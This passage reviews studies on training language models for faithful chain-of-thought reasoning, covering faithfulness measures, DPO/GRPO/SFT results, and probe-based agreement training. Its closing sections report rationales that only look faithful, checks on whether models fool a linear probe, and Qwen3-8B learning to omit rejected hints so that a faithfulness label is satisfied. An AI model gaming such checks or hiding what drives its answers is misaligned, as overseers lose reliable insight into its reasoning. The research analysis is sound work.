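Sun and colleagues used a framework they call FaithMATE to test how far gains carry over. A model writes 40 rationales for each question, and the researchers score them all with one measure. The highest-scoring rationale is preferred and the lowest-scoring one is rejected. The researchers then train the model on the preferred rationales with SFT or on the pairs with DPO, and compare it with the original model on six measures.

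Five of the measures are contextual: early answering, adding mistakes, filler tokens, paraphrasing and CC-SHAP. The sixth is the unlearning test of parametric faithfulness. The researchers trained on every measure except CC-SHAP. Combining these five targets with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, two datasets and two training methods gave 60 training runs. The table shows how often training on one measure raised another.

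| Trained on | Tested on | OpenBookQA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contextual measure | Parametric measure | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Parametric measure | Contextual measures | 24 of 30 | 23 of 25 |
| A contextual measure | Other contextual measures, without CC-SHAP | 45 of 72 | 51 of 72 |

Even if training had no effect, about half of the scores would rise by chance, so the results in the last row are only moderately good. Sun and colleagues conclude that parametric faithfulness is the more reliable training target.

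This conclusion depends partly on leaving out one run. The LogiQA results exclude the Llama model trained with SFT on the parametric measure because it did so badly on the contextual ones, but they include the Llama models trained with SFT on contextual measures. With the excluded run restored, parametric training raised contextual measures in 24 of 30 cases (80%) instead of 23 of 25, and one of those 24 gains was just 0.0001. Contextual training raised the parametric measure in 83% of cases. Parametric training still did slightly better on the four contextual measures other than CC-SHAP, raising them in 75% of cases, compared with 67% for training on another of the four.

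The average gains were small. The parametric score runs from 0 to 1, and training on it directly raised it by 0.048 on OpenBookQA and 0.032 on LogiQA. Training on a contextual measure raised the parametric score by 0.008 to 0.040. Parametric training raised the filler-token score by about 0.02, which means that replacing the rationale with dots lowered the probability of the original answer by about 2 percentage points more than it had before training.

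Most of the changes are probably too large to come from the choice of test questions. Sun and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals for two of the six combinations of model and dataset, and 43 of the 50 intervals in each excluded zero. For Gemma3-4B on LogiQA, however, nine of those 43 changes were declines, and five of the eight contextual training runs clearly lowered the parametric score. The intervals don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

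Training that improves one measure can worsen another. Training on added mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, including all six on OpenBookQA. A model that changes its answer after any change to its rationale will pass the added-mistakes test but fail the paraphrasing test.

Combining trained models made this conflict clearer. For Llama3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, Sun and colleagues added the weight changes from training on early answering to those from training on filler tokens. The filler-token score rose from 0.15 to 0.38, while neither model alone had exceeded 0.18. But the paraphrasing score, which should be zero, moved further from zero, from −0.022 to −0.040. The combined model had become more sensitive to both the content and the wording of its rationale.

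### What the measures reward

Sun and colleagues read the Qwen2.5-7B rationales whose contextual scores rose most after DPO training on OpenBookQA. These covered 27 questions, 15 of which had large gains on more than one measure. On those 15, the usual change was that the rationale now supported the model's answer. One question was what decaying vegetation helps make possible, and the answer is gas-powered motors. Before training, the model wrote that gasoline does not specifically relate to decaying vegetation, then chose that answer anyway. After training, it wrote that gasoline comes from fossil fuels, which form from decaying vegetation. The early-answering score rose from −0.14 to 0.99.

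A rationale can support the model's answer without being true. On another question, about which wheel would stop a car quicker, the trained model wrote that wet brake pads increase friction because water acts as a bonding agent, and chose them. The answer was still wrong, but the early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. Of the 15 answers with gains on several measures, four (27%) were wrong, compared with about 11% of the original model's answers overall. Fifteen is a small sample, but the measures clearly do not penalize a false rationale that leads to a wrong answer.

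Some gains depended on where the rationale stated the key fact. One question was how we can see that fur color is inherited, and the correct answer was that kittens look like their parents. The original rationale explained inheritance first and then went through the options. After training, the model examined the options before settling on one, and the early-answering score rose from 0.00 to 0.96. Sun and colleagues interpret this as less post-hoc reasoning. But the early-answering test cuts the rationale short, so a model could also raise its score by putting the decisive sentence at the end, without changing how it reached the answer.

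Eight of the questions had large gains only on added mistakes. Their rationales shrank from an average of 899 characters to 730, mostly because the model repeated itself less. This is a more convincing improvement in dependence, because a model that states each step only once has less text from which to recover the original answer after a mistake. Having less repetition may also make a rationale more vulnerable to mistakes.

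### The cost in computation and accuracy

The measures differ enormously in cost. On an A100, a data-center graphics card, Sun and colleagues needed these average times to evaluate one instance.

| Measure | Time |
|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.04 seconds |
| Early answering | 0.04 seconds |
| Adding mistakes | 3.9 seconds |
| Paraphrasing | 5.4 seconds |
| CC-SHAP | 5 minutes |
| Parametric (unlearning) | 20 minutes |

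If an instance is one rationale, scoring 40 rationales for a single question would take more than 13 hours with unlearning and less than 2 seconds with filler tokens. Sun and colleagues ruled out GRPO because it would have to score new rationales throughout training, which would take too long.

Training on filler tokens raised the parametric score about four-fifths as much as training on the parametric measure itself. It is a reasonable first choice for a team with limited computing power, although it lowered Gemma3-4B's parametric score on LogiQA. The unlearning score also needs the irrelevant-sentence control that Mitsuhashi and colleagues used, which would require more computation.

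Training for faithfulness did not usually reduce accuracy. On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose in all 30 runs, by an average of 7.8 percentage points with SFT and 6.3 with DPO. On LogiQA, it rose in 17 of 30 runs, and average accuracy barely changed. Averaged across all measures, faithfulness rose by 0.020 with DPO and 0.013 with SFT.

The gains in accuracy may not come from greater faithfulness, because SFT improved accuracy more and faithfulness less. Practice on the dataset's questions and answer format could explain much of the gain. A useful control would train on rationales chosen at random from the same 40. If accuracy rose just as much, choosing faithful ones would have contributed nothing to the gain.

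### Accuracy and dependence can move separately

*Breaking the Chain* gives clearer evidence that a model can become more accurate without depending more on what it writes. In its four tasks, the model fills in a structure from which a fixed program can compute the decision:

- In RiceChem, the model marks a chemistry answer against a checklist, and the marks add up to a grade.
- In AVeriTeC, it answers yes/no questions about a claim, and the answers determine the verdict.
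- In TabFact, it writes a query that tests a statement against a table.
- In CRUXEval, it traces a short program's variables line by line and then gives the output.

The researchers edited these structures and used DPO to train two models to follow the edits. The preferred response gave the decision that the edited structure implied, and the rejected response kept the original decision. The table shows accuracy, the rate at which the decision matched the model's own unedited structure, and the strict score, which requires a match both before and after the edit.

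| Task | Model | Accuracy | Match before the edit | Match before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Qwen-3 8B | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.73 |
| RiceChem | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.17 → 0.34 | 0.35 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.29 |
| AVeriTeC | Qwen-3 8B | 0.63 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.31 → 0.29 |
| AVeriTeC | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.26 → 0.29 |
| TabFact | Qwen-3 8B | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 |
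| TabFact | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.46 → 0.76 | 0.20 → 0.22 | 0.17 → 0.18 |
| CRUXEval | Qwen-3 8B | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.37 |
| CRUXEval | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.24 → 0.49 | 0.32 → 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.34 |

On AVeriTeC, Qwen's accuracy rose by 29 points while its strict score fell slightly. After training, 93% of its verdicts matched its own answers to the yes/no questions, but the match disappeared in 64% of cases when the researchers edited those answers, up from 41% before training. Checking only whether the verdicts agreed with the written answers would have suggested that the model had become much more faithful.

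On RiceChem, Qwen's grades depended much more on its checklists after training, but its accuracy stayed at 30%, which can happen when the checklists themselves are wrong.

The tasks probably differ in whether the model needs the structure. The 11 models tested without a structure averaged 82% accuracy on AVeriTeC, so the claim itself was often enough to reach the right verdict. A RiceChem grade is a weighted sum of checklist marks, which is hard to guess from the student's answer alone.

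Three training runs with different random seeds gave similar results in most cases. The exception was Llama on CRUXEval, where the strict score of 0.34 had a standard deviation of 0.14, so its apparent gain could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also tried making the decision depend on the structure without any training, by having the model pass its structure to a program that computed the decision. In most cases this almost eliminated the gap between how often the decision matched the structure before the edit and how often it matched both before and after. But accuracy, averaged over 12 models, fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval. On RiceChem it went from 28% to 29%. Some small models had trouble writing a valid request to the program, which may explain part of the loss. The rest probably came from wrong structures, which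 the models could previously ignore.

### DPO and GRPO at different model sizes

*Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025) compares the two training methods on four sizes of Qwen2.5. DPO used about 1,200 preference pairs based on GSM8K. GRPO used a similar number of GSM8K questions, with four responses to each and rewards for correct numbers and the required format. Every model was tested on the same 200 questions.

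| Model size | Accuracy after DPO (%) | Accuracy after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.5 | 25.0 |
| 3B | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| 7B | 43.5 | 72.0 |
| 14B | 74.0 | 75.5 |

GRPO was far better at 7 billion parameters and worse at 1.5 billion and 3 billion. At 14 billion, the two methods differed by only three questions. Both did worse at 3 billion than at 1.5 billion, which Mohammadi and colleagues attribute to using the same training settings for every size. The table may therefore reflect how well those settings suit each model more than how each method's performance depends on size.

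One study comparing GRPO and DPO concludes that GRPO has more potential to improve faithfulness. A larger model rated the rationales of 14-billion-parameter models for coherence and correctness, giving 0.75 to those trained with GRPO and 0.58 to those trained with DPO. On a second score, which checks whether the rationale logically implies a reference solution, GRPO got 0.49 and DPO 0.31. Neither score tests whether changing the rationale changes the answer, so the results suggest that GRPO's rationales were better but not that the model used them more. The comparison also leaves out the untrained models, so it is impossible to tell whether either method improved on them.

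### Matching the rationale to the internal computation

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded models for rationales that matched what was happening inside the model. They studied three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks. In each task, the model could use a particular strategy, describe it, do both or do neither.

In the multiplication task, the strategy is to add partial products. To multiply 39 by 44, the model writes 156 and 1,560 and adds them to get 1,716. If the researchers change 156 to 160, a model that adds the two numbers will write 1,720, while one that has memorized the answer will still write 1,716. Hong and colleagues used tests like this to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal states whether the model is adding.

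The second task uses two-step questions, such as "Who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse?" The strategy is to identify Justin Bieber first, and the probe is used to check whether the internal states represent him. In the third task, the prompt contains a misleading hint, and the probe predicts whether the hint influenced the answer.

Each response gets two labels. $B_{\text{INT}}$ is 1 if the probe finds the strategy inside the model, and $B_{\text{CoT}}$ is 1 if the rationale shows it. The agreement score is

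$$\mathrm{CIA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F_1^{+} + F_1^{-}\big)$$

An $F_1$ score combines the share of relevant cases a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are right. Here the rationale acts as the classifier, and the probe provides the labels treated as correct. $F_1^{+}$ covers cases where the model used the strategy, and $F_1^{-}$ covers cases where it did not. The probes were right on 83% to 91% of new examples, so a model whose rationales always reported its strategy accurately might still score below 1.

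For DPO and GRPO, the reward for a response $y$ adds agreement to accuracy:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{base}}(y) + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[B_{\text{CoT}}(y) = B_{\text{INT}}(y)\big]$$

with $\lambda = 1$. A third method, rejection sampling, fine-tunes the model on those of its own responses in which the two labels agree. The table gives the agreement score averaged over the three models.

| Task | Before training | Rejection sampling | DPO | GRPO |
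|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Hints | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Multiplication | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

GRPO did worst here in most cases, although Mohammadi and colleagues had found it better than DPO at 7 billion parameters. The two studies rewarded and measured different things, so neither shows which method is better in general. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, training lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points on the first two tasks, and average accuracy on multiplication rose from 58% to 69% with either rejection sampling or DPO.

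Agreement can improve because the model reasons differently or because it describes its reasoning differently. Hong and colleagues found that the model reasoned differently in multiplication. Among responses whose labels had improved, changing the partial products affected 29% of answers before training and 72% after. These figures overstate the typical effect, because a response often counted as improved because the probe found addition only after training. The change across the whole test set was smaller.

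On the other two tasks, training mainly changed what the models reported. Interventions on the strategy changed about 60% of the answers both before and after training. Gains carried over between these two tasks, by 0.09 to 0.17, but hardly at all between either of them and multiplication. Learning to describe a computation accurately seems to be a different skill from learning to carry out the written steps.

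### When the rationale is wrong

The main objection to training a model to depend on its written reasoning is that a model that follows every altered step will also follow its own mistakes. In an example from *Breaking the Chain*, a program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives 4 and then 8. The researchers change the 4 in the written trace to 7. The model then counts as faithful if it answers 14 and unfaithful if it answers 8, even though the program returns 8.

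The larger Qwen models did especially badly on this test. Qwen3-235B's answers matched its unedited traces 74% of the time, but its strict score was 0.16. Size alone does not explain this, because Llama-3.1 70B had the highest strict score of the 12 models, at 0.43. The researchers infer that models that are good at code can compute the answer directly from the program without using the trace. Their answers then really don't depend on the trace, but this also protects the user when the trace is wrong. GPT-4 similarly lost points on GSM8K for rejecting altered steps.

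*Breaking the Chain* found that, in most cases, models followed edits that made a correct structure wrong more often than edits that made a wrong structure correct. This counts against the idea that low scores mainly reflect good judgment, because models that resisted edits when they recognized errors should accept corrections more readily than false changes. The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because the researchers could correct only structures that the model had got wrong, and those questions were probably harder.

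An unchanged answer is therefore hard to interpret, since the model may have either ignored the planted mistake or corrected it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) separates recoveries in which the model points out the error from those in which it gives the right answer without mentioning it. A model that writes "that should be 4, not 7" has used its rationale and explained why its answer departs from it. Only a silent recovery suggests that something outside the rationale determined the answer.

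Silent recovery may be uncommon when models make their own mistakes. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases where a model makes an error and later corrects it without saying so, and found none except where the model had probably seen the question during training. GPT-3.5's additions are a clear exception, since most of its incorrect rationales led to correct sums. Models may also react differently to planted errors than to their own, so recovery rates from editing experiments may not apply to ordinary use.

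One reply to the objection is that a model's sensitivity to a step should depend on whether the step is sound. For a yes/no question, let *s* be the share of rationales that support the right answer. Let *a* be the share of those that the model follows, and *b* the share of misleading rationales that it follows. If the model gives the opposite answer whenever it rejects a rationale, its accuracy is

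$$sa + (1 - s)(1 - b)$$

A model that follows every rationale has an accuracy of *s*, the share of its rationales that are good. Suppose a more critical model follows 95% of the good rationales and 50% of the misleading ones. If 80% of the rationales are good, its accuracy is 86%, a gain of 6 points. If 95% are good, its accuracy is just under 93%, a loss of about 2 points, because it rejects more good rationales than misleading ones. Being critical helps most when a model's rationales are poor, as they often are in small models, but a small model may also be worse at telling good steps from bad ones.

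Most current measures count following a false step as success. The strict score in *Breaking the Chain* does too, although the experiment includes both corrections and false edits. Reporting results for the two separately would show whether training had made the model more responsive to sound steps or just more likely to follow any step. In the DPO pairs, the preferred response is currently whatever decision fits the edited structure, but for a false edit it could instead identify the error and then give the right answer.

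### Rationales that only look faithful

Training can also make a rationale look better without changing what determines the answer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues saw this when they penalized unfaithful reasoning. In the multiplication task, for example, a model that remembers that 39 times 44 is 1,716 could still write partial products that add up correctly.

To test whether the models had only learned to fool the linear probe, Hong and colleagues ran interventions and also measured agreement again with methods they had not used in training. For multiplication, for example, they checked whether the model attends to the partial products as it writes the sum. Average agreement rose on these additional measures for every model, task and training method, so the gains do not seem to come from fooling the probe.

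But the probe is only half of the score, and the label for the rationale is easier to satisfy. In the hint task, a language model judges whether the rationale shows awareness of the hint, and it counts a mention even if the rationale rejects the hint. In one example, a bag of five lemons costs $2.00, and the prompt suggests that each lemon costs $0.10. Qwen3-8B calculates the correct price of $0.40 and explains why the suggestion is wrong. The judge labels this as acknowledging the hint. If the probe detects no influence from the hint, the two labels disagree and the rationale counts as unfaithful, even though it is honest and helpful.

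A model can fix this disagreement by not mentioning hints that it rejects. This was the largest change in Qwen3-8B after DPO on the hint task, occurring in 8.2% of test cases. The alternative measure for this task uses the same judge, so it could not reveal the problem. A better label would distinguish a rationale that says the hint determined the answer from one that mentions the hint and explains why the hint is wrong.

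On Hong and colleagues' two-step questions, a response counts as "faithful but wrong" if its rationale names the wrong intermediate person and the probe finds that same person inside the model. Such a match helps trace the source of an error, but it doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these questions stayed at about 27% under all three training methods, while its agreement score rose from 0.51 to as much as 0.71.
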